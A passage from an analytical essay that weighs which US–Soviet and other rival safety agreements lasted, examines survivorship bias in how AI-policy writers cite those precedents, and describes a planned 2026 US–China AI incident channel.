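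### How much the costly agreements restrained

A sceptic can reply that the superpowers gave up less under these treaties than it appears. Both carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, so the test ban changed where they tested more than how much. The American missile defence programme already had weak political support at home before 1972. It survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the Vice President broke a tie, and the United States shut down its single permitted site in 1976 after a few months of operation. The SALT II ceilings allowed most of the new missiles that each side was planning.

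Similar doubts apply to the later treaties. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow research institute, describes the New START ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads as comfortable for both countries and notes that both had earlier cut their arsenals faster than START I and II required. Good Authority's *Good to know as New START expires, what's next*, by contrast, credits START I with removing about 80 percent of the strategic nuclear weapons then existing. But the Cold War had ended, and both governments would have scrapped many of those weapons without a treaty.

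In *An Approach to Naval Arms Control*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Gray (1989) argues that, as a general rule, the easing of relations that makes an agreement possible also makes it less important. The rule fits the treaties of 1987 and 1991 well but fits SALT II badly, because the two sides kept observing its limits while relations worsened. Gray considers arms control "modestly unhelpful" but admits that the evidence is hard to interpret. The United States had some 12,000 to 13,000 strategic warheads in 1989, and with arsenals of that size even a well-designed limit might not visibly change either side's security.

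A treaty's cost also differs from one group to another. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that lead people to support a treaty: disarmament, a more stable balance, and an advantage over the other side. Successful agreements, Maurer argues, have served more than one of these aims, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty advanced all three. It set back the officers and engineers who were building missile defences but was a gain for the senators who had voted against those defences, a difference that a single "high" cost rating in a table hides. A treaty with several kinds of supporters can last even when one group loses a great deal.

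My own weighing of these doubts would differ from case to case, but two restraints are hard to explain away.

The United States retired a submarine in 1985 to comply with a treaty it had never ratified. Under another treaty, signed in 1987, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. Maurer points out that this treaty covered only two countries and only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It still survived disputes over Kosovo, Georgia and Crimea before the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, as RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) recounts.

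The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits the sceptic's argument better. By 2002 the United States wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers, so the treaty kept it further from what it would otherwise have done. Russia was also too weak to punish withdrawal severely. The United States left, and Russia's main response was to renounce START II, which had not taken effect.

### The Indian Ocean talks

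In 1977 the Carter administration and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their forces in the Indian Ocean. The Americans planned to freeze both sides' forces at current levels and then discuss reductions, so neither side would have had to withdraw anything at first.

Even a freeze proved hard to define, because each side was trying to keep its own position while freezing the other's. After the second round in September 1977, the chief American negotiator, Warnke, reported good progress and a long list of disagreements in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)*. The Soviet delegation wanted to ban aircraft carriers with "strike" capabilities, and the Americans answered that all their carriers had several uses. The Americans wanted to finish building their base on Diego Garcia, which the Soviets thought inconsistent with a freeze. The Americans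 wanted to ban support facilities for all submarines, and the Soviets only for those that carried ballistic missiles. The Soviets also wanted to be free to move their port visits elsewhere if they lost the use of Berbera, in Somalia.

Warnke nonetheless hoped to settle many of these points in December. But by then the Soviet Union was backing Ethiopia in a war with Somalia, and in January 1978 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for postponing the next round. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Carter's national security adviser recommended going ahead, on the understanding that Warnke would deliver "a stiff message" about Soviet activities in the region. Carter agreed, and the two sides met in February but never held another round.

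The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* records what officials planned to tell Moscow in July 1979. They would say that the Soviet Union had increased its forces during the fighting and that turmoil in Iran and Afghanistan had changed the region. They would add that Washington remained committed to the talks and hoped to resume them in calmer times. Instead, after the Iranian revolution and the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States expanded the base on Diego Garcia and sent more ships.

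The sceptic's explanation fits this case. The crisis made the United States want the forces that a freeze would have ruled out, so it lost interest in the freeze. But the same war did not stop the talks on long-range nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. State Department's history of American policy in the Horn of Africa, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance quarrelled over whether to link those talks to a Soviet withdrawal. Vance argued that a treaty mattered far more than American frustration with Soviet conduct in Africa. The talks continued and produced SALT II. Limits on the central nuclear arsenals were hardly a smaller sacrifice than a freeze in one ocean, so how much the two governments wanted each agreement better explains the difference.

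### Soviet proposals for limits at sea

Moscow kept proposing naval limits for more than thirty years. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, a study for the research organisation RAND, traces the proposals from a Mediterranean plan of 1957 to nearly two dozen initiatives between 1986 and 1989. In some, Moscow wanted nuclear-free seas, or areas where neither side could hunt the other's missile submarines. At a European security conference in Vienna in March 1989, the Soviet Union's allies proposed limiting each side to six to eight naval exercises a year, each lasting no more than two weeks, and banning large exercises from busy shipping lanes.

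The United States rejected all of these proposals. American officials argued that their country, which lay between two oceans and reached its allies by sea, could not accept limits that would barely affect a land power. Lacy largely agrees that the proposals were one-sided. The thresholds would have covered large American ships while leaving out land-based Soviet naval aircraft and largely ignoring submarines, of which the Soviet Union had many more.

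These refusals are consistent with the view that states avoid limits requiring major concessions, but they are weak evidence for it. Moscow asked for far more than it offered, so the refusals don't show whether the same governments would have accepted a fair deal. Lacy also doubts that Soviet leaders knew what they wanted or expected to get it.

Washington also refused the measures in the package that would have demanded little of it. One was to give 42 days' notice of large exercises. Lacy expected this to make little practical difference, because interested governments generally knew about American exercises already. A Soviet admiral said his navy had known about a big 1989 Pacific exercise a year in advance. Vice Admiral Charles Larson nevertheless told Congress in 1989 that such measures were unnecessary and would set "an undesirable precedent" for including navies in other negotiations.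 But in March 1990 Carl Ford, a Pentagon official, said the United States might accept advance notice of some exercises if it kept its freedom to operate.

Larson's worry shows why it is hard to call a measure cheap. Announcing an exercise takes almost no effort, but a navy that agrees to announce exercises may find it harder to refuse limits on them later. The Soviets may have refused the military and embassy links in 1984 because of a similar political concern. A sceptic could therefore count both proposals as costly, but "cheap" would then mean "acceptable to both sides", and saying that cheap measures win agreement would explain nothing.

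Lacy divides naval confidence-building measures into the "manageable but marginal" and the "unmanageable and unacceptable". This resembles the sceptic's view of the 1972 agreement, but Lacy is judging proposals from the late 1980s and adds that modest arrangements may still help.

### Cheap measures that did little or broke down

In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Moscow had wanted a promise that neither country would use nuclear weapons against the other. Washington refused because its plans for defending Western Europe relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. Its negotiators diluted the text into general promises of restraint. The two sides agreed to begin urgent consultations if there was a risk of nuclear war.

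The agreement's first test came within four months, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Soviet leaders knew the attack was coming and did not consult Washington beforehand. When Brezhnev threatened to send troops unilaterally, the United States put its forces on alert before it answered. The leaders exchanged messages, but they would have done so without the agreement, and it is hard to find anything that either side did differently because of it. Neither government ever withdrew, so the agreement counts as lasting. The sceptic suspects that the hotline and the naval rules stayed in force because nobody had a reason to end them, and this agreement is the best example of that in the table.

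The telephone lines between the two Koreas show that a measure can break down even when it is very cheap to keep and the danger of an accidental clash on their border is real. The two governments opened the first line in 1971 and later added many others. North Korea cut lines in 2010, after the South blamed it for sinking a warship, and again in 2013 and 2016. In June 2020 it cut them because activists in the South were sending propaganda leaflets across the border. It restored them in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later over a military exercise, resumed in October, and stopped again in April 2023.

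North Korea could make a point by cutting the lines because the other side wanted them open, and it lost little by doing so because it seems to have valued them less. A measure that is cheap to keep can also be easy to give up in protest. The United States did something similar in 1985 when it cut the social programme of the naval review. The hotline's low cost therefore cannot by itself explain why neither superpower closed it to punish the other. Moscow and Washington must also have thought that a working line was worth more than the gesture.

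### Why similar rules did not restrain China

American and Chinese forces meet in much the same way as American and Soviet forces did, and Redden and Saunders list three sets of rules for these encounters. The two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998, which provides for regular meetings on safety. Both also take part in a voluntary code for unexpected encounters between warships, and both are bound by the international collision regulations. The 1998 agreement is vaguer than the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, and the voluntary code has no way to settle disputes. But Redden and Saunders conclude that the rules at sea, taken together, were clear enough for both sides to avoid dangerous encounters if they wanted to.

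The encounters happened anyway. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and military contacts stopped for more than a year. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American survey ship, 75 miles south of Hainan Island, and a Chinese crewman tried to snag its towed sonar with a grappling hook.

China objects to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and minerals. The United States, like most countries, regards these as international waters for military purposes. Redden and Saunders argue that China harassed American ships and planes there to make surveillance riskier, hoping Washington would do less of it. They call this tactic a "threat that leaves something to chance", a phrase from Thomas Schelling.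 A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but that "we care about national security more".

This changes what each side gave up by following the rules. The Soviet navy lost a useful form of harassment by keeping clear of American ships, but gained protection for its own. China could put pressure on the Americans through the danger of a collision, so a measure that removed the danger would have removed the pressure too, however little money or equipment it required. In the terms of the harassment game, China saw a larger reward in crowding an American ship, and a smaller expected loss from an accident, than the Soviet navy did.

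Redden and Saunders found that the three conditions that had brought Moscow to the table were too weak in China's case:

- **Fear of escalation.** Chinese leaders thought they could contain an incident.
- **Similar exposure.** Most US–China incidents took place near China, where only the American side had surveillance ships and planes to protect.
- **Political relations.** China needed good relations with the United States for its economic growth, but its leaders did not expect an incident to do lasting damage.

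The two navies behaved differently far from home. Redden and Saunders describe the navies' encounters during anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden as cooperative and professional. The same officers could follow the same rules where China had nothing to gain from breaking them, which is good evidence that motive mattered more than wording or training.

In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought that China's interests might change over the next ten to fifteen years, as its navy grew and sailed further. Chinese intelligence ships have since appeared off Hawaii and Alaska, and in 2014 the two governments added more detailed rules for encounters. Yet China's greater exposure has not so far been enough to prevent risky intercepts of American aircraft. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 in two years, more than in the decade before.

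The communication links did no better. Kurt Campbell, then the White House official responsible for Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans tried the emergency lines, the phone rang for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime safety talks and two other military contacts. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024.

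China had its own reasons for staying silent. Some Chinese officials see crisis lines as a seat belt that encourages the Americans to drive faster. That view may be mistaken, but a government that holds it has reason not to answer when an American calls. It would see the line as a security risk with no benefit, whatever the installation cost.

### What still works between Washington and Moscow

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 while promising to respect the limits, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report for 2024, according to which Russia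 was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it for part of it. As with SALT II, the limits lasted for several years after the legal arrangements around them had broken down.

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's main limits for another year. The United States let the treaty expire without responding, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Twelve days later, a senior State Department official denied that the two countries had an informal understanding to observe the limits, RFE/RL's *New START* reported.

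The less demanding arrangements have held up better. In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the hotlines with the United States were still working, and that the agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place and Moscow did not intend to dismantle them. His remarks appear in Kunitsyna's *Ryabkov Announces the Preservation of Elements of Strategic Stability with the US*, a report for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it also said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Russia chose to keep the launch notices while dropping the inspections, as the sceptic would expect.

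The notices take little effort, and they are useful because an unexpected launch is one of the things most likely to cause a false alarm. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* recommends extending the launch agreements that Russia has with the United States and with China to all five long-established nuclear powers. In August 2026, however, Russia's foreign ministry rejected a call by the United States and 40 other countries for at least a day's notice of missile and space launches, according to RT's *Russian Foreign Ministry Calls US Appeal on Missile Launch Notices Untenable* (2026). Russia kept an old promise to give notice while refusing a similar new one, so habit and who proposes a measure probably matter, along with how much effort it takes.

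The naval agreement's status is less clear. Ryabkov does not mention it in the Vesti report, which is weak evidence either way. The rules have not prevented dangerous conduct. In March 2023 a Russian fighter damaged the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

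Broader talks have barely restarted. Ryabkov said in October 2026 that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia and the US Have No Dialogue on Arms Control, Ryabkov Said* (2026). In November, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

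### What sixteen cases can support

Of the sixteen US–Soviet arrangements, eight were cheap and eight were costly. The two governments agreed on six of the cheap ones, and all six are still formally in force. They agreed on five of the costly ones. All five outlasted at least one crisis, but only the test ban remains in force.

| | Agreed | Outlasted a crisis | Still in force in late 2026 | Never agreed |
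|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **High cost** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Agreements therefore did not need to be cheap to survive a crisis, but the cheap ones were more likely to last for decades. This is partly because governments wrote end dates into SALT II and START I, while the cheap measures continue unless someone acts to end them. Staying formally in force is also an easy test to pass. The Prevention of Nuclear War agreement is still in force, but it has had no visible effect.

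Relabelling three rows of the table would reverse the main finding on necessity. If the sceptic is right that the test ban, the missile defence treaty and the SALT II limits cost little, the only costly agreements that lasted are the treaties of 1987 and 1991. Neither faced a crisis as dangerous as those of 1973 or 1983, so the table would contain no costly agreement that survived a Cold War crisis.

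The agreements are also not independent of one another. The same two governments made all of them, often with the same officials, and signed the naval rules and the missile defence treaty within two days at one summit. If Moscow and Washington were unusually afraid of nuclear war, that fear alone could explain why most of the surviving agreements lasted, whether cheap or costly.

All three cheap arrangements from outside the US–Soviet relationship broke down at some point, although they cost no more to run than the hotline. A failure rate cannot be estimated from three cases chosen partly because they are well-known failures. But they do show that rivals will sometimes abandon a cheap safety measure in the kind of crisis it was meant for, particularly when one side thinks the danger is under control or sees the danger as useful.

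## Correcting for survivorship bias when the measures are cited for AI

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from cases that lasted while leaving out those that failed or never reached agreement. Writers on AI policy can easily make this error because a measure that lasted is much easier to find than one that did not. The hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents are all still formally in force, and someone who knew only about these three would probably conclude that modest safety measures between rivals last. That conclusion looks weaker once the list also includes the telephone lines that North Korea kept cutting and the naval proposals that Washington refused.

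### Where cases drop out of view

Some measures are never proposed, because governments tend to avoid treaties they expect someone to break, as Downs and colleagues argue. Dimitrov (2006), in *Science and International Policy*, complains that research on cooperation studies how policies came about and ignores subjects on which there is no agreement. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, in *International Nonregimes*, give tactical nuclear weapons and small arms as examples. Leaving such subjects out makes cooperation look easier than it is. A list of agreements also leaves out rivals who sometimes restrain themselves without one, as the two navies did in 1969, which causes a smaller error in the other direction.

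Other measures fail during negotiation. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute most of these failures to monitoring. Each side has to see enough of the other's forces to rule out cheating, but inspectors who see that much may also learn how to attack those forces. If that danger is too great, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides. Most US–Soviet agreements therefore covered weapons that each side could count without sending inspectors.

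In 1964, for example, the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspections, but the Soviet Union refused. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, American officials had privately decided that they did not want inspectors in their own weapons factories either. Satellites later made it possible to check similar limits from space, and the two governments agreed to some of them in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

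Leaving out refused proposals makes agreement look easier than it was and hides why they were refused. Measures that needed inspectors often failed in negotiation, so many of those that survived, including the hotline, needed no inspection. But counting every refusal as a failure would overcorrect, because some proposals were never serious attempts at agreement. The appendix reports that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and look bad. The proposed 1964 freeze was serious enough, but the technology that could have made it work did not yet exist.

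A third group of measures came into force and then lapsed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan left the treaty system in 1934. Leaving out such cases makes agreements look more durable than they are, but it also hides what the lapsed ones achieved while in force. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval limits of those years with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade.

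An agreement can also stay in force while one side ignores it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention had no inspections, and the programme was exposed only by defectors. Judged only by whether it is still in force, the convention has survived as well as the hotline.

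Finally, people forget some of the measures that last. Few outsiders have heard of the 1989 agreement to announce large strategic exercises, because it has caused no trouble. Leaving out such cases makes survival look rarer than it is, which is the opposite of the usual error. But the forgotten measures also include some that did nothing, such as the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war. Leaving those out makes the remembered measures look more typical of those that lasted, so lasting looks like better evidence of usefulness than it is.

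### How the survival rate depends on the list

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024), a Lawfare article, cites the agreements of 1963, 1971 and 1972, all of which survived. That would be weak evidence even if the three had been picked at random. If only 37 percent of all such agreements lasted, three random picks would still all be survivors about one time in twenty.

Choosing cases because they lasted makes the figure almost useless. Suppose rivals sign twenty agreements, each with an independent one in five chance of lasting. A writer looking for three that lasted would find them about 79 percent of the time.

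Of the sixteen US–Soviet arrangements in the earlier comparison, eleven lasted, or 69 percent. Adding the five cases marked with an asterisk, which are later or involve other countries, lowers the rate to 11 out of 21, or 52 percent. Several of the classifications are debatable, and there are good reasons to try four changes:

- **Count two weak survivors as failures.** The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war had no visible effect, and SALT II never became binding.
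- **Drop two Soviet naval proposals.** Lacy doubted that Soviet leaders expected to get the limits they asked for at sea, so neither those limits nor the notice of exercises that came with them may have been a serious offer.
- **Count the US–China maritime talks as lasting.** They resumed after the break of 2022, and the comparison counts the 1972 naval agreement as lasting even though its review missed its date in 1985.
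- **Add two refused American proposals.** Coe and Vaynman's appendix includes the 1964 freeze and a 1957 proposal for a complete ban on nuclear tests, with inspections. Neither was in the comparison.

**Survival rates under different choices**

| Choice | US–Soviet cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| The three agreements Ruhl cites | 3 of 3 (100%) | – |
| The comparison as it stands | 11 of 16 (69%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
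| Two weak survivors count as failures | 9 of 16 (56%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Without the two Soviet naval proposals | 11 of 14 (79%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| US–China maritime talks count as lasting | 11 of 16 (69%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| With two more refused proposals | 11 of 18 (61%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Both changes that lower the rate | 9 of 18 (50%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Both changes that raise it | 11 of 14 (79%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |

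The rates in the last column are probably too low, because the five extra cases include well-known breakdowns. But no reasonable set of choices gets the rate back to 100 percent.

A government deciding whether to propose a measure needs the list that includes refused proposals, because it needs to know how often rivals refuse. Those refusals no longer matter once both sides have signed. All 11 signed US–Soviet agreements lasted, compared with 11 of 16 when the other five cases are included. For cheap signed measures alone, the figures are six of six and six of nine. For a measure that already exists, the doubtful cases therefore matter less than whether the new rivals resemble the United States and the Soviet Union.

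The best sample of hotlines would be the later ones inspired by the Moscow line. According to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, that line's success led other rivals to set up hotlines, and Washington and Beijing announced one in 1998. Governments set up these lines before anyone knew how they would turn out, so a full list of them would not be biased by hindsight. Both later sets of lines in the comparison, between the Koreas and between the American and Chinese defence ministries, failed in crises.

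### Why the hotline's survival is weak evidence

The number of survivors is only part of the problem. The sceptic and the defender would both have expected the hotline to last, so its survival does little to settle their dispute.

Bayes' rule shows how little it settles. The rule gives the odds on a claim after new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

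Suppose one of the two readings is right and each is equally likely at first, so the odds on the defender's reading are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the hotline had a 95 percent chance of lasting if the defender is right and a 90 percent chance if the sceptic is. These numbers, like those in the table below, are invented for illustration. The hotline's decades of survival then change the odds to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, which raises the probability that the defender is right from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

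More surviving agreements of the same kind would not help much. If ten agreements all lasted, with the same chances each time, the probability would rise to only 63 percent. Even that figure assumes the ten are independent, which agreements between the same two governments are not.

Evidence is more useful when the readings predict different things, as they do for two episodes in the hotline's history. In 1977 Moscow privately asked President Carter to stop using the line for routine business, which is more likely if Soviet leaders valued it for emergencies. In October 1973 Brezhnev sent his most dangerous message through another channel, which is more likely if the line made little difference.

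**Illustrative effect of three pieces of evidence, taken in turn**

| Evidence | Chance if the sceptic is right | Chance if the defender is right | Probability that the defender is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| The hotline stayed in force | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Moscow's private request in 1977 | 20% | 40% | 68% |
| Brezhnev's use of another channel in 1973 | 60% | 30% | 51% |

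In this example the second and third pieces cancel, but each moves the estimate far more than survival does. A reader who thinks Brezhnev had an unrelated reason to avoid the line would set the two chances in the last row closer together and end up closer to the defender's view.

The hotline's survival would be better evidence for the defender's reading if the hotline had been costly to keep, because the sceptic would then have expected it to close. If its chance of lasting had been 30 percent on the sceptic's reading and 90 percent on the defender's, its survival would have raised the probability that the defender was right from 50 to 75 percent.

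### The war that did not happen

Survivorship bias also applies to the crises themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, so nobody can compare a crisis in which these measures failed completely with one in which they worked.

Peace was almost no evidence for the hotline in the earlier example, where the yearly risk of war was 1 in 1,000. It is somewhat better evidence if the danger was larger, but luck could still explain it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four serious crises each carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war. The two countries would have had about a 66 percent chance of getting through all four. If good safety measures had cut the danger to 1 percent per crisis, that chance would have been about 96 percent. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after seeing peace, put the probability of the 1 percent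 case at about 59 percent. Even that may be too high, because a full-scale nuclear war might have left few people to draw lessons from it.

Near misses do not solve the problem, because people can read the same near miss in opposite ways. The exchange of 10 June 1967, which began with Kosygin's threat, can count as evidence that the hotline calmed a crisis or that it inflamed one. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what would have happened without the hotline.

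Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and notes that several of their authors acknowledge problems of this kind. We cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise, the nuclear age happened only once, and the surviving records may be biased.

### How writers on AI use the precedents

Seven pieces on US–China AI policy show how people use these precedents. Six appeared in 2025 or 2026. The seventh, Ruhl's article, is from June 2024 but makes the most detailed case of the seven for copying the hotline. The sample is small and not random, so it can show kinds of argument but not how common each one is.

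Two of the others make a general case for cooperation. Zhu (2026), in the China Daily article *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, quotes Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) reposts a *Foreign Affairs* essay. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, and discusses how Washington shared with Moscow its technology for controlling nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is a paper for computer scientists. R Street, which published *AI Dialogue with China*, is a Washington think tank that opposes binding agreements on AI.

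**Precedents and failures in seven pieces on AI policy**

| Piece | Precedents | Failures it mentions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | The agreements of 1963, 1971 and 1972 | China ignoring crisis lines | An AI hotline is politically feasible, but both sides would have to use it. |
| RAND | Sharing nuclear locks with Moscow | Lack of similar cooperation with China and Pakistan | Contacts between experts now may help cooperation later. |
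| QOSHE | Sharing nuclear safety technology with Moscow | The US–China AI talks of 2024, but nothing from the Cold War | Intense rivals can find ways to cooperate. |
| Zhu, quoting Teng | US–Soviet nuclear risk reduction in general | None | The same logic applies to AI. |
| *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* | Nuclear arms control in general | The end of New START | Nuclear policy is a satisfactory template. |
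| R Street | The hotline, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention | The two treaties | Governments should talk but sign nothing binding. |
| Godek and Elmgren | US–China maritime safety talks | None in the summary | Talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. |

Five of the seven mention a failure of some kind, but they treat these failures in quite different ways.

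RAND's commentary makes the best use of the cases in which the United States did not share nuclear weapon locks, by comparing them with a case in which it did. It suggests that earlier contact between experts made the difference. It also says the United States refused to help Pakistan partly because American officials feared that safer weapons would tempt Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. Three countries are too few to test either explanation, but a reader can see what evidence would count against each.

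Ruhl acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that nobody can rerun history without hotlines, but then suggests that China's habit of ignoring crisis lines may be an even stronger reason to work on them. If answered and ignored calls both count in favour of hotlines, nothing in the record can count against them. An unanswered line is a problem worth fixing, but it gives no reason to expect a new line to do better.

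Teng names no measure, so the parallel is hard to check. The QOSHE essay is more specific and attributes the failure of the 2024 talks to Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats. That failure offers a useful lesson, but the essay's only Cold War evidence is still a single success.

Godek and Elmgren state conditions under which talks last, which is better than only citing a success. However, their model is the maritime talks that China cancelled in 2022 over Taiwan. Those talks were already regular and narrow, which leaves only the third condition, that both sides see some value in the talks, to explain the cancellation. After any breakdown, an observer can say that one side no longer saw value in the talks, so the condition would be more useful if someone could check it beforehand.

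R Street's selection of treaties is biased towards failures, which can mislead as much as a bias towards survivors. It uses two failed treaties to argue against binding agreements and the hotline to argue for talking, but leaves out binding treaties that held, such as the 1963 test ban. It also says that the naval treaty merely reorganised competition, whereas Coe and Vaynman find that the treaty held down spending on large warships for years.

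Academic writers seem to pay more attention to failure. Hatz finds that several study the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and draw warnings from its rejection. Wasil and colleagues examine five agreements or groups of agreements and record a suspected violation for each. Their study accounts for cheating and collapse, but it leaves out proposals that governments never accepted, because all five cases began with a signed agreement. Hatz's listed search terms include arms control and the International Atomic Energy Agency but not hotlines or naval agreements, so the review may have missed work on such measures.

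Specialists in these measures are more cautious than general commentators. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, recommends new rules for autonomous ships and aircraft but finds that successful confidence-building measures "have been rare in practice". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, expects the Cold War record to offer only some guidance on AI, because both the technology and the rivalry are different. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, by contrast, states that the superpowers "successfully discharged" their responsibility through arms control agreements. That summary leaves out the many proposals they rejected.

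### What a single survivor can prove

Citing only the measures that survived is defensible if the claim is modest enough. One clear counterexample refutes the view that bitter rivals cannot cooperate on safety at all, however many other measures failed. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) makes this kind of modest claim when it concludes that even bitter rivals can recognise when they need rules. The hotline and the naval agreement are enough to support that, and so is the QOSHE essay's single example.

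To say that an AI agreement will probably last, a writer has to know how often similar agreements failed, including the ones that nobody remembers. Many writers show that Washington and Moscow managed to cooperate, then recommend a measure for Washington and Beijing as though it were likely to succeed. The recommendation may still be sound, because a measure that requires little of either side can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, but the writer should then defend it on those grounds.

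An example of a measure that lasted also proves only that measures of that kind are possible. The hotline proves that rivals can keep a communication line open for decades, but not that they can limit a technology they both want. The test ban and the 1987 missile treaty are better precedents for limits on AI, since each required both sides to give up something they valued.

Some arguments from history do not depend on a measure having succeeded. Hatz points out that the Baruch Plan, though it failed, shows that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful technology. Writers cite it to argue that equally ambitious ideas for AI deserve a hearing. Its failure makes such ideas look less likely to succeed, but it does not weaken the argument for considering them.

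### A procedure for citing a precedent

1. **State the claim.** Decide whether the precedent is meant to show that something is possible, that it will probably last, or that it will make people safer.
2. **Match the difficulty.** For a claim about what is possible, cite a case that demanded as much of the parties as the new measure would.
3. **Choose the cases before looking at the results.** For a forecast, write down which agreements count and then find out what happened to all of them. Include refused proposals if the new measure is still only a proposal.
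4. **Count the doubtful cases both ways.** Give the range of rates, not just the one that suits the argument.
5. **Find out why the parties agreed.** Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. A precedent is weaker if the new rivals lack the motive that produced it.
6. **Look for evidence beyond survival.** A claim that a measure made people safer needs evidence of what they did differently because of it, such as private decisions, changed orders or calls that someone answered.

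A fair citation of the hotline might read: "The United States and the Soviet Union kept an emergency line working through every crisis after 1963, and it probably helped on two days in June 1967. Similar lines between the two Koreas and between the American and Chinese militaries have gone unanswered in crises."

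## Applying the test to the US–China AI incident channel

The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 has not been through a crisis, so there is no survival to explain yet. We can still ask what each government gives up to maintain the channel, what the channel would change, and when either government would gain by keeping quiet about an incident.

### What the two governments agreed

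Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI, the first since May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without talking, given how fast the technology was moving.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials led by He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and that American controls on chip exports stayed off the agenda. Earlier that month, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had reported plans for talks devoted exclusively to AI, but the AI discussion took place within a round of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times,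 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as placing it under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines from both accounts. They agree on three points:

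- The two countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.
- The next exchange is due in November 2026.
- They will set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

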